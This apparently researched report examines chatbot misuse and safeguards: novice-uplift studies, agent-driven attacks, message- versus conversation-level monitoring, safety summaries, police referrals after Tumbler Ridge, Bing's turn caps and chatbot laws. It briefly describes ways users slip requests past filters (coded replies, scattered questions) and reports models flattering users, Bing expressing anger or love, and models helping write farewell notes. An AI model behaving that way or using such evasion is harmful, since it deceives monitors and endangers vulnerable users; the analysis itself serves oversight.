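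The system can't know whether Dora is really a student. Emil may have been venting, or he may be worried because his brother-in-law takes the medicine and keeps mixing up his tablets. If Emil made the remark in one chat and asks the question in another, a system that reads only the current chat has no reason to treat him differently from Dora. OpenAI's safety summaries, short notes carried between chats in rare high-risk cases, are meant to supply the missing context.

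In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases, its updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, but by only 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the improvement for harm to others was 52% with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how often ChatGPT would still mishandle Emil's question. It also reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for ordinary requests such as birthday poems, but less so for innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones, like Dora's.

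Conversation history is most useful for catching careless people. Anthropic observes that openly stated malice often suggests an unsophisticated user, and that the company can't reliably identify intent in highly technical work with both good and bad uses. Sometimes the first clue comes from outside the chat, as in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

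### Novices with and without a model

To find out whether a model makes a beginner more capable, researchers need to give some beginners a model and compare them with others who have only the internet. They use proxy tasks, which require skills similar to dangerous work but produce nothing dangerous.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

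Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Only nine people succeeded, so this is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The partial results suggest some benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In an analysis of all the tasks combined, which they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely. The range of uncertainty was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

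These participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show the hand movements involved. Heavier use of the models didn't significantly predict success at growing cells. People with models asked for their first materials sooner, but they were about as likely as the others to ask for the right ones. Their belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without models grew more confident that one would have helped.

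Models gave novices a much larger advantage on work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested two groups on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, each did coding tasks under only one of these conditions.

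Overall, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (range of uncertainty 2.63 to 6.87, where 1 would mean no effect). They also beat experts, who had the internet but no models, on three of the four test sets with an expert comparison. However, the written results come from only ten people. The tests required no practical laboratory skill, which is probably one reason the advantage was so much larger than in the laboratory trial.

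Zhang and colleagues argue that single-question tests probably understate the danger, because people can troubleshoot and refine their plans over hours. Their own results offer limited support for this, since the models often scored higher alone than novices did after working with them for hours. People in the Oxford medical trial also failed to get the full benefit of the models' knowledge.

Neither study compared a conversation with a single answer, so both measure the effect of having access to a model. Most of the evidence that conversation itself helps with misuse comes from cases such as the failed rocket test. The number of messages doesn't reliably indicate how much help someone got. For example, one researcher working on a dangerous strain of bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly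 clerical.

Both studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and today's are much stronger. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but says it can't give the same assurance about its current models. The laboratory result therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about what a beginner could do with a model released this autumn.

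### When agents do the work

Conversation may matter less as misuse moves to agents, models that use other software to carry out many steps on their own. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that attackers used an agent to steal login details in bulk in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE, no human operator was involved in the troubleshooting. An attacker with such an agent has less reason to return to a chat and ask the model why a step failed.

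This objection is strong for hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and found that 80% of them had misused Claude Code. The attacker with the highest risk score used about as many techniques as many medium-risk attackers, but differed from them in using an agent that linked the stages of the attack and made decisions along the way.

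People who used only the chat window had risk scores statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used agents. The scores combine the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage, so they don't show whose attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, and these may not represent all misuse. Still, their data gives no reason to treat chat-only users as a less serious risk.

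The objection is weaker for fraud, because someone still has to talk to the victim, even if that is an agent. No person wrote the dating-app characters' messages, but each victim was still having what looked like an ordinary chat.

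## Monitoring messages, conversations and accounts

No single exchange revealed the dating-app studio's deception. Whether a company catches a case like that depends partly on whether its monitoring system analyzes single messages, whole conversations or entire accounts.

A system that monitors messages checks one turn at a time. It can act before the model replies, and it works well when a message is dangerous on its own, such as a request for help building a bomb. But it can't distinguish whether "How much would be enough?" is about paint or poison, and it would let the Lisbon fraudster's deposit reminder through.

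A system that reads the whole conversation can assess that reminder in light of what came before it. It can also detect gradual changes, such as a user's claims about a secret mission growing larger over fifty messages. It misses anything the user wrote in a different chat.

Monitoring an account over time can reveal patterns across conversations. It can show that someone keeps returning with reworded versions of a request that the model refused, or that a year of routine price enquiries all serve the same illegal purchase. However, an account doesn't always correspond to one person, since a family may share one and a banned user may open another. It also requires a company to keep and examine far more private text. Even then, the company sees only what people type and has to guess what they intend to do.

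OpenAI monitors messages, conversations and accounts. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message can seem harmless alone while a pattern within or across conversations suggests something worse. Automated systems first search for warning signs. These systems include classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained staff then review the flagged content, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Users can appeal.

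### How false alarms add up

Dangerous conversations are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose people hold a million conversations of ten messages each, and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter catches 80 of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

If the filter judges every message separately, each harmless conversation has ten chances to set it off. The number of harmless conversations with at least one flag is

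$$999{,}900 \times (1 - 0.999^{10}) \approx 9{,}950.$$

A filter with the same error rate that judges each conversation once flags about 1,000.

| | One decision per message | One decision per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 9,950 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flagged conversations that are dangerous | 0.8% | 7.4% |

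At five minutes per conversation, the staff who check the flags would need about 840 hours to review the message filter's results and 90 hours to review the conversation filter's.

A conversation filter wrongly flags fewer ten-message conversations than a message filter with the same false-positive rate only because it makes one decision instead of ten. A message filter with a rate of 0.01% would do just as well as a conversation filter with a rate of 0.1%. A real conversation filter might also have a higher error rate, since a long conversation can be harder to judge than a message. A company that reads each conversation once, at the end, can't stop a dangerous reply in the middle. If it rereads the conversation after every message, it makes ten decisions again, though they will often agree because they cover much of the same text.

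The figure of 9,950 also assumes that a false alarm on one message doesn't make another in the same conversation more likely. In practice, false alarms cluster, because someone like a nurse asking about overdoses uses alarming words in message after message. The filter still wrongly flags about 10,000 messages, but they fall in fewer conversations. If each affected conversation contains five of them on average, the filter flags about 2,000 harmless conversations, and nearly 4% of the flagged conversations are dangerous. If the filter always wrongly flags either all ten messages in a harmless conversation or none, it flags 1,000 harmless conversations, the same number as the conversation filter.

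Because false alarms cluster, the filter flags fewer harmless conversations, but the same people, such as the nurse, keep setting it off. Misses cluster as well. If every message the fraudster sends looks innocent, reading ten of them doesn't give the filter ten independent chances to catch him.

Small error rates add up when a company monitors an account for a year. If a harmless user has one ten-message conversation a day and errors are independent, the message filter has a 97% chance of flagging that user at least once in the year, and the conversation filter has a 31% chance. A rule that counts any flag against the account would therefore affect almost everybody. If the company acts only after the conversation filter has flagged three conversations, the chance drops to about 0.6%. But that rule gives little protection to the nurse or to a crime novelist, whose false alarms come from their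 work.

### Filters that read requests and replies together

Some safety filters check the user's message and the model's reply separately. A user can exploit this by asking the model to reply in code, so that the reply appears to be about baking and only the request shows what "flour" stands for. Other users scatter a forbidden question through a long, innocent-looking text and ask the model to reassemble it. Some developers now use classifiers that check the request and the reply together, often with the earlier conversation, which makes them more likely to identify what the reply means.

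Monitoring costs more when the system has to read more text. A system that rereads the whole conversation after each message processes a total of 55 messages over a ten-message conversation and 5,050 over a hundred-message one, unless it can reuse its earlier work. Developers can limit the expense by running a cheap check on everything and sending only suspicious conversations to a slower, more capable model.

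A second check can also remove many false alarms. Suppose a slower model reads the 1,080 conversations that the conversation filter flagged, and keeps 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. That leaves 72 dangerous conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so 42% of the remaining flags are right. However, the second check also discards eight dangerous conversations that the filter had caught. The calculation also assumes that the slower model makes different mistakes from the filter. If both flag the nurse's questions, the second check won't remove that false alarm.

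A separate classifier may be most useful in long conversations, where OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's own safeguards can weaken. A user who has spent hours persuading the chatbot has not been trying to influence the classifier, although the classifier could also make more mistakes on a very long text.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, are meant to carry a warning sign like Emil's remark about his brother-in-law from one chat to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, for now only when there is a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI doesn't say what a user has to write to trigger one. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should create a summary, how much of the earlier conversation is relevant, and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries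 for "a limited time" but doesn't specify how long.

ChatGPT uses a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and then answers more cautiously. OpenAI says it doesn't use the summaries for personalisation, so they should not affect a request for a lunch recipe.

OpenAI used difficult cases to test the summaries and new training on how to use earlier context. The table lists all four gains in safe responses.

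| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Without the starting rates, a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 10% to 15% of the total, or from 60% to 90%. The 16% gain could mean that ChatGPT was already doing well or that the update hardly helped.

We can still calculate the highest possible starting rate, because a model can't respond safely more than 100% of the time. If safe responses to harm-to-others cases across conversations rose by 52% of their earlier rate, that rate was at most 66%. If OpenAI means 52 percentage points, it was at most 48%. Either way, GPT-5.5 Instant failed at least a third of these tests without the updates. It presumably does better in ordinary use, since OpenAI chose hard cases.

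The summaries are not always accurate. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A summary that mistook a line from someone's crime novel for a threat could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to that person in later chats. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct their summaries, though they can delete ordinary saved memories.

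### Patterns across many users

Some patterns of misuse show up only when a company compares accounts. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that looks for such patterns without staff reading the chats. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups that are too small. Analysts see the remaining groups, which might have titles such as "Help with tax forms".

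Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, though no individual conversation had broken the rules. To protect people's privacy, Clio discards groups of conversations below a minimum size, so it would miss a rare danger such as a single person planning an attack. Clio can help a company decide which classifiers to build, but the company still needs those classifiers to find individual cases.

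Anthropic has since used privacy-preserving analysis to count specific things, as in its research on disempowerment and on how fluently people use AI. Google researchers took a different approach in 2025 with a system called Urania. Clio depends on a model to leave out personal details, and the model can slip up. Urania adds random noise to the grouping and counting, which gives a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In the guarantee's simplest form, if $D$ and $D'$ are two collections of chats that differ by one conversation, $M$ is the analysis and $S$ is any set of possible results, then

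$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, adding or removing any one conversation barely changes what the analysts are likely to see. But the noise makes the results less accurate and can hide small groups altogether.

### People who read the chats

People read some chats too, though the use of classifiers and summaries may give users the impression that only software does. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the codename Project Lily, according to a 404 Media investigation recounted in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors can't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's stored memories, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI runs the text through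 a filter that removes personal information, but warns on its page about the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that the contractors read chats to judge the quality of ChatGPT's replies. They check whether a reply answers the question and look for faults such as emojis, condescension and sycophancy. Separate teams handle safety monitoring, looking for threats and signs of self-harm. A contractor may therefore read what a person tells ChatGPT about a failing marriage, even though nothing in the chat is dangerous.

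In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about how private their chats are. They say "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A court has not yet allowed them to sue on behalf of other users.

Tech Times UK notes that OpenAI's policy allows authorised staff and service providers to see users' content for purposes such as improving its models. The dispute is about whether users understood and agreed to this. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats, the company didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article was published. Constantin contrasts this with Google's Gemini, which carries a notice that people review some saved chats, and with Anthropic, which confirmed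 that it uses human review for users who opt in.

European law may be stricter on this point. The European Union's highest court ruled in September 2025 that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them. By that reasoning, OpenAI would have to tell its European users about the contractors even if it removed usernames.

A company can let users opt out of quality review without losing much, because that review needs only a sample of chats. An opt-out would weaken safety review more, because someone planning violence would be among the first to use it.

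### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and an educator at the secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. Police found her dead in the school, apparently by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

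OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, set out its version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and staff had then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but didn't tell the police, because they didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. The shooter also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users failed to catch. The company discovered it only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

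OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government has complained about the delay, saying that OpenAI's representatives attended a planned meeting with its officials the day after the shooting without mentioning the account, and asked for an RCMP contact a day later.

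The existing filter had already flagged the account, so a more sensitive one would not have changed the decision in June 2025. If anything failed, it was the human judgment after the flag and the detection of her second account. OpenAI's staff also learned nothing from banning her about what she would do next.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers recommended alerting the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. The province also alleges that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. No court has tested either claim.

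The strongest evidence on the first claim would be the chats and OpenAI's internal discussion of them. The chats are not public, and the province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to hand them over. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers saw signs of a plan or only a disturbing interest in violence. The claim about the telephone call is even harder to settle, because it depends on what the police would have done with the information eight months before the attack.

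OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families. It argues that the case belongs in British Columbia because it involves the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools. The attorney general responds that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the account.

### When to tell the police

At the time of the ban, OpenAI reported users to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It still requires an imminent and credible risk, but O'Leary wrote that it now applies the test more flexibly, because someone planning violence may never tell ChatGPT the target, the means or the timing. OpenAI would have referred the shooter's account to the police under the new criteria. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company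 didn't answer when asked for the exact date of the change.

New referral criteria don't automatically apply to messages that were already flagged. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

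There is a serious case for reporting more to the police. They may know things that a chatbot company doesn't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before, and those facts may make an ambiguous message alarming. Banning a user from the chatbot also doesn't change that person's plans. Another question is who should decide what to report. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points to the gap between OpenAI's promises and concrete plans to carry them out, and argues that the law should impose enforceable duties.

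One argument against a wider reporting rule is that it would catch people by mistake. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers find 1,000 accounts a year that look as worrying as the shooter's did in June 2025, and one of the owners goes on to attack someone. Reporting all 1,000 might prevent that attack, but it would also send the police to 999 people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI has said it avoids excessive enforcement partly because a police visit can be distressing, and it can be dangerous for someone who is mentally ill or has a hostile relationship with the police.

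Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a legal duty to report what users write would push companies to watch everyone more closely. The same reasoning would presumably apply to email, text messages and documents in online storage, which also pass through technology companies.

Wider reporting might also deter people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor, and the chatbot can encourage them to see one. If they expect the police instead, they may keep quiet or move to a model on their own computer, where no company is watching. Society would then lose the warning and the chance to help. OpenAI's threshold for telling the police covers only harm to others, but few people know exactly where it lies, so suicidal users may also be deterred.

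People still confide in therapists even though therapists in many places have a duty to act on a serious threat, which suggests that limits on confidentiality don't silence everyone. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant before calling anyone, while OpenAI's reviewers usually have only the text. It is hard to estimate how much monitoring would deter people from confiding in chatbots, because the logs don't include conversations people chose not to have.

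Geist proposes that companies publish their criteria for reporting users, along with yearly totals of what they disclose to governments and the police. If the totals also showed how many referrals uncovered a real danger, a measured rate would replace the invented figure of one in 1,000. The case for wider reporting would be strong at a rate of one in ten and very weak at one in 100,000.

### Oregon and alerts to parents

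Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 17 November 2026, raises a similar problem about telling parents. It accuses the company of breaking the state's consumer-protection law by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing it was not. The state is seeking $2.035 billion in the Multnomah County Circuit Court, according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026).

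OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) describes two of the state's more specific allegations. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's consent if they are under 18, but the state says the company often fails to confirm that a parent agreed. The state also says that ChatGPT for Teens, which links a parent's account to the child's, didn't alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health.

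These are allegations, as is the state's claim that ChatGPT conversations have led to young people's suicides. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no particular incident in Oregon prompted the suit, which draws on cases across the country. OpenAI responded that it would keep working with experts and building safeguards such as parental controls.

The allegation about missing alerts could be true even if the product worked as OpenAI intended. In its April account of its safety work, OpenAI wrote that it may notify parents in the rare cases where its systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. A question about eating disorders wouldn't necessarily count as a sign of acute distress. Parents can't read the chats, and a notification contains only what they need to keep the child safe. Because Oregon is suing under a consumer-protection law, much may depend on what OpenAI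 led parents to expect.

If parents received an alert for every mention of a risky subject, many of the alerts would be about homework. Such alerts could also endanger some children, such as a teenager who asks about self-harm because of what is happening at home. Others would stop asking once they knew their parents would be told. OpenAI's higher threshold keeps more of these conversations private, but the company may send no alert about a teenager in serious trouble who asks only short, factual questions.

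## Limits, warnings and legal duties for chat products

Alerts to parents come after a chat has gone wrong. Companies also try to prevent trouble by limiting how long a chat can run, telling users more about the model, or switching models when the subject becomes sensitive. Several American states now require some of these measures.

### Bing's limit of five exchanges

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users, with no cap on conversation length. Within days, users were publishing chats in which it seemed angry or afraid. In one, Bing wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" when a user who had asked it several questions turned out to be a journalist (Prakash, 2023). Bing also told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, which unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards, according to GeekWire.

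Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, linked the problem to chats of 15 or more questions and suggested two causes. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Copying tone depends more on what users write than on how much. The journalist's "several questions" may also have been far fewer than 15.

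On 17 February, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the context.

Microsoft defended the cap by reporting that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The second figure understates how many chats the cap affected. A chat of 50 messages has 25 exchanges, so the cap also cut off chats that would have gone past five exchanges but ended before 25. Microsoft didn't report how many of those there were.

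Users objected, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, promising longer chats later (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). By June 2023, the limits were 30 turns per session and 300 per day (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*), so a session could last twice as long as the chats in which Microsoft had first noticed trouble.

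We don't know how much the cap helped. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023) describes the cap as a remedy for "conversational drift" but doesn't compare the rate of bad replies before and after. Microsoft was also changing the product daily, so even a clear improvement could have had another cause.

A cap on chat length makes less sense if personal content affects a model's answers more than length does, as the tests of sycophancy suggest. It would still limit how many objections a user can make and how many personal details build up. But in arguments over false claims, such as the one about traffic lights, two of the four models had given in about half the time within five exchanges. Memory weakens a cap further by carrying personal details into the next chat.

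A strict usage cap would also affect the wrong people. It would interrupt a programmer or a novelist several times a day, while someone who talks to a chatbot every evening out of loneliness might never reach it.

### Breaks, fresh starts and closed chats

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a gentler measure in ChatGPT, a reminder to take breaks. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the pop-up, which tells users they have been chatting a while and asks whether it's a good time for a break. They can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". The reminder is meant for people who lose track of time, but everyone else has to make an extra click. OpenAI gives no figures on how many people stop chatting when they see it.

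Someone who returns from a ten-minute break continues the same conversation, including whatever had led the model astray. Starting a new chat clears the context but doesn't reduce the hours a person spends chatting. If Clara is losing sleep, a reminder to take a break suits her better, while a programmer whose chat is full of failed attempts needs a new one. Neither measure does much for someone who wants the conversation to stay as it is, like the users in the delusion logs who pasted their chatbot's personality into each new chat.

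Some Claude models can end a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that Claude may do this when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect them, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic developed the feature mainly in case models have welfare that needs protecting. It would be a weak safeguard for users, because they can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message to continue the old one.

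Anthropic also tells Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, an exception that a hard cap like Bing's lacks. The exception seems right, because ending the chat would cut a suicidal person off from a source of help when they most need it.

Parents can set quiet hours during which a teenager's ChatGPT account doesn't work, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Quiet hours protect sleep more directly than counting messages does, though a teenager can open a different chatbot.

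### Disclaimers

ChatGPT displays a standing notice that it can make mistakes and that users should consider checking important information. Greussing and colleagues tested a similar warning on 508 people in Germany in the first of their two sunscreen studies. Everyone read a chat about nanoparticles, and some were also warned that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its quality uncertain.

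The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Trust was far more closely linked to people's existing attitudes to chatbots than to the warning. More than half of the participants failed a recall check on what they had been told about the sources, but excluding those participants didn't change the result, so inattention doesn't fully explain the warning's weak effect.

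The chat in that study contained no errors, so the study couldn't show whether a warning helps people tell true claims from false ones.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Five of the answers were wrong. Participants trusted these about two points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, so they could often tell the difference. But 36% thought it was accurate to attribute a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, and 27% accepted the wrong advice about chest pain.

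Disclaimers had no consistent relationship with whether people would seek a second opinion, and people seem to have reacted more to the advice than to the warning. When answers included a disclaimer, the share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% for sound advice about a rash to 89% for the claim that heartburn is never dangerous. The share was 88% for wrong advice about a rash with no disclaimer.

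Tentative wording didn't work as a warning either. Participants rated accurate, tentatively worded answers as sounding more confident than wrong, confidently worded ones. They may have used "confident" to mean something like "convincing".

This is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied one feature at a time would provide. The 15 answers didn't cover every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, everyone saw them in the same order, and the disclaimers were worded differently. The researchers also judged the answers' accuracy without asking a clinician. Still, the two studies give companies little reason to rely on a general notice. A specific instruction, such as to call an ambulance for chest pain, tells the user what to do, though neither study directly compared specific instructions with general notices.

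### Showing users the model's internal signals

A disclaimer stays the same whatever the model is doing. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a display that changes with each message. It shows how strongly the model's internal activity points towards six traits: empathy, toxicity, romance, sycophancy, sophistication and sounding robotic.

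Each trait has a direction, like the assistant axis. It is the difference between the average activations of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when told to show the trait and when told to show its opposite. If $v$ is that direction and $a$ is the model's activations at the end of the user's latest message, the score is

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

The software can calculate this before the model writes a word, so in principle it gives advance notice.

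All 246 participants first read a chatbot's instructions, predicted its traits, chatted with it for ten minutes without a display and rated it again. They then repeated these steps with a second chatbot. This time 81 had no display, 85 saw a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, with a history and a cue marking the largest change.

People with either chart gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the internal scores than people without one did. The updating chart did better than the fixed one when the researchers compared ratings with the average score over the whole chat (p = .037), but not when they used the final score. Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the model.

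The study does not establish that the display helped people predict the model's behaviour, because the researchers measured error against the same signals that the chart showed. If the chart was inaccurate, a person who copied it could have scored better than one who judged the replies correctly. One participant saw the updating chart, ignored it, and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" after reading its replies. The researchers counted this as a large mistake because the internal empathy score was negative throughout. But the replies did read as supportive, so the score may have been wrong.

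In the first session, people's ratings also moved further from the internal scores after people chatted with the model. Karny and colleagues take this to mean that reading replies doesn't reveal what the model is doing. The result could equally mean that the scores don't capture much of what is in the replies.

The researchers also checked the scores by instructing the model to show a trait at a level from 1 to 10, and the scores followed the level closely. Messages designed to bring out a trait moved its score in the expected direction, but for sycophancy in the ordinary assistant the average rise was only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for empathy. The display may therefore be least informative about one of the changes that users most need to notice. To settle the question, independent readers would have to rate the replies, and researchers would have to test whether people with a chart rely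 less on bad replies.

For most people, the drawback would be a more crowded screen. Most companies that build on another developer's model can't add the display, just as they can't use activation capping.

### Switching to another model

A provider can change the model that answers instead of asking users to notice trouble. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that a router, the software that picks a model, would send some chats with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

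By October 2025 OpenAI was changing where it sent sensitive messages from people who had selected a faster model. These messages would go to GPT-5 Instant, which answers more quickly than a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that retraining that same month improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, but that improvement doesn't show how often the router detects distress.

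Distress is harder to recognize when people reveal it gradually. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested six models against standards set by support workers. Two Claude models met the standards in 68% to 97% of conversations where the signs of distress appeared together, and in 59% to 87% where they were spread out. The gap was larger for the other models. A router that looks for the same signs would probably have the same difficulty. OpenAI's router decides message by message, but it can use the earlier conversation.

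Switching models also helps only if the second one behaves better. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a test in which Transluce, a nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Leading models encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions less often than earlier ones, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress was apparent.

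Routing took some control away from ordinary users. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But users who don't know that a switch has happened have no reason to ask.

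Many of these subscribers were attached to GPT-4o, and thousands protested when OpenAI announced its retirement in January 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 replies from GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, and found no difference in empathy. Users may have missed a familiar style, or the scoring may have overlooked what they valued. People can reasonably object to an unannounced switch even if the replacement is just as empathetic. A small label on the reply disclosing the switch would address much of that complaint.

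### What the chatbot statutes require

California and New York were the first states to pass laws specifically for companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in October 2025. The table describes both laws as they were enacted.

| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Who is covered | Operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations | Operators of systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, using remembered details, unprompted questions about feelings and personal dialogue |
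| Notice that it isn't human | When a reasonable person could be misled; always for users known to be minors | For everyone, at the start and every three hours |
| Breaks | A reminder every three hours for known minors | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published procedure, including referral to crisis services | A procedure for detecting risk and referring users to crisis services |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

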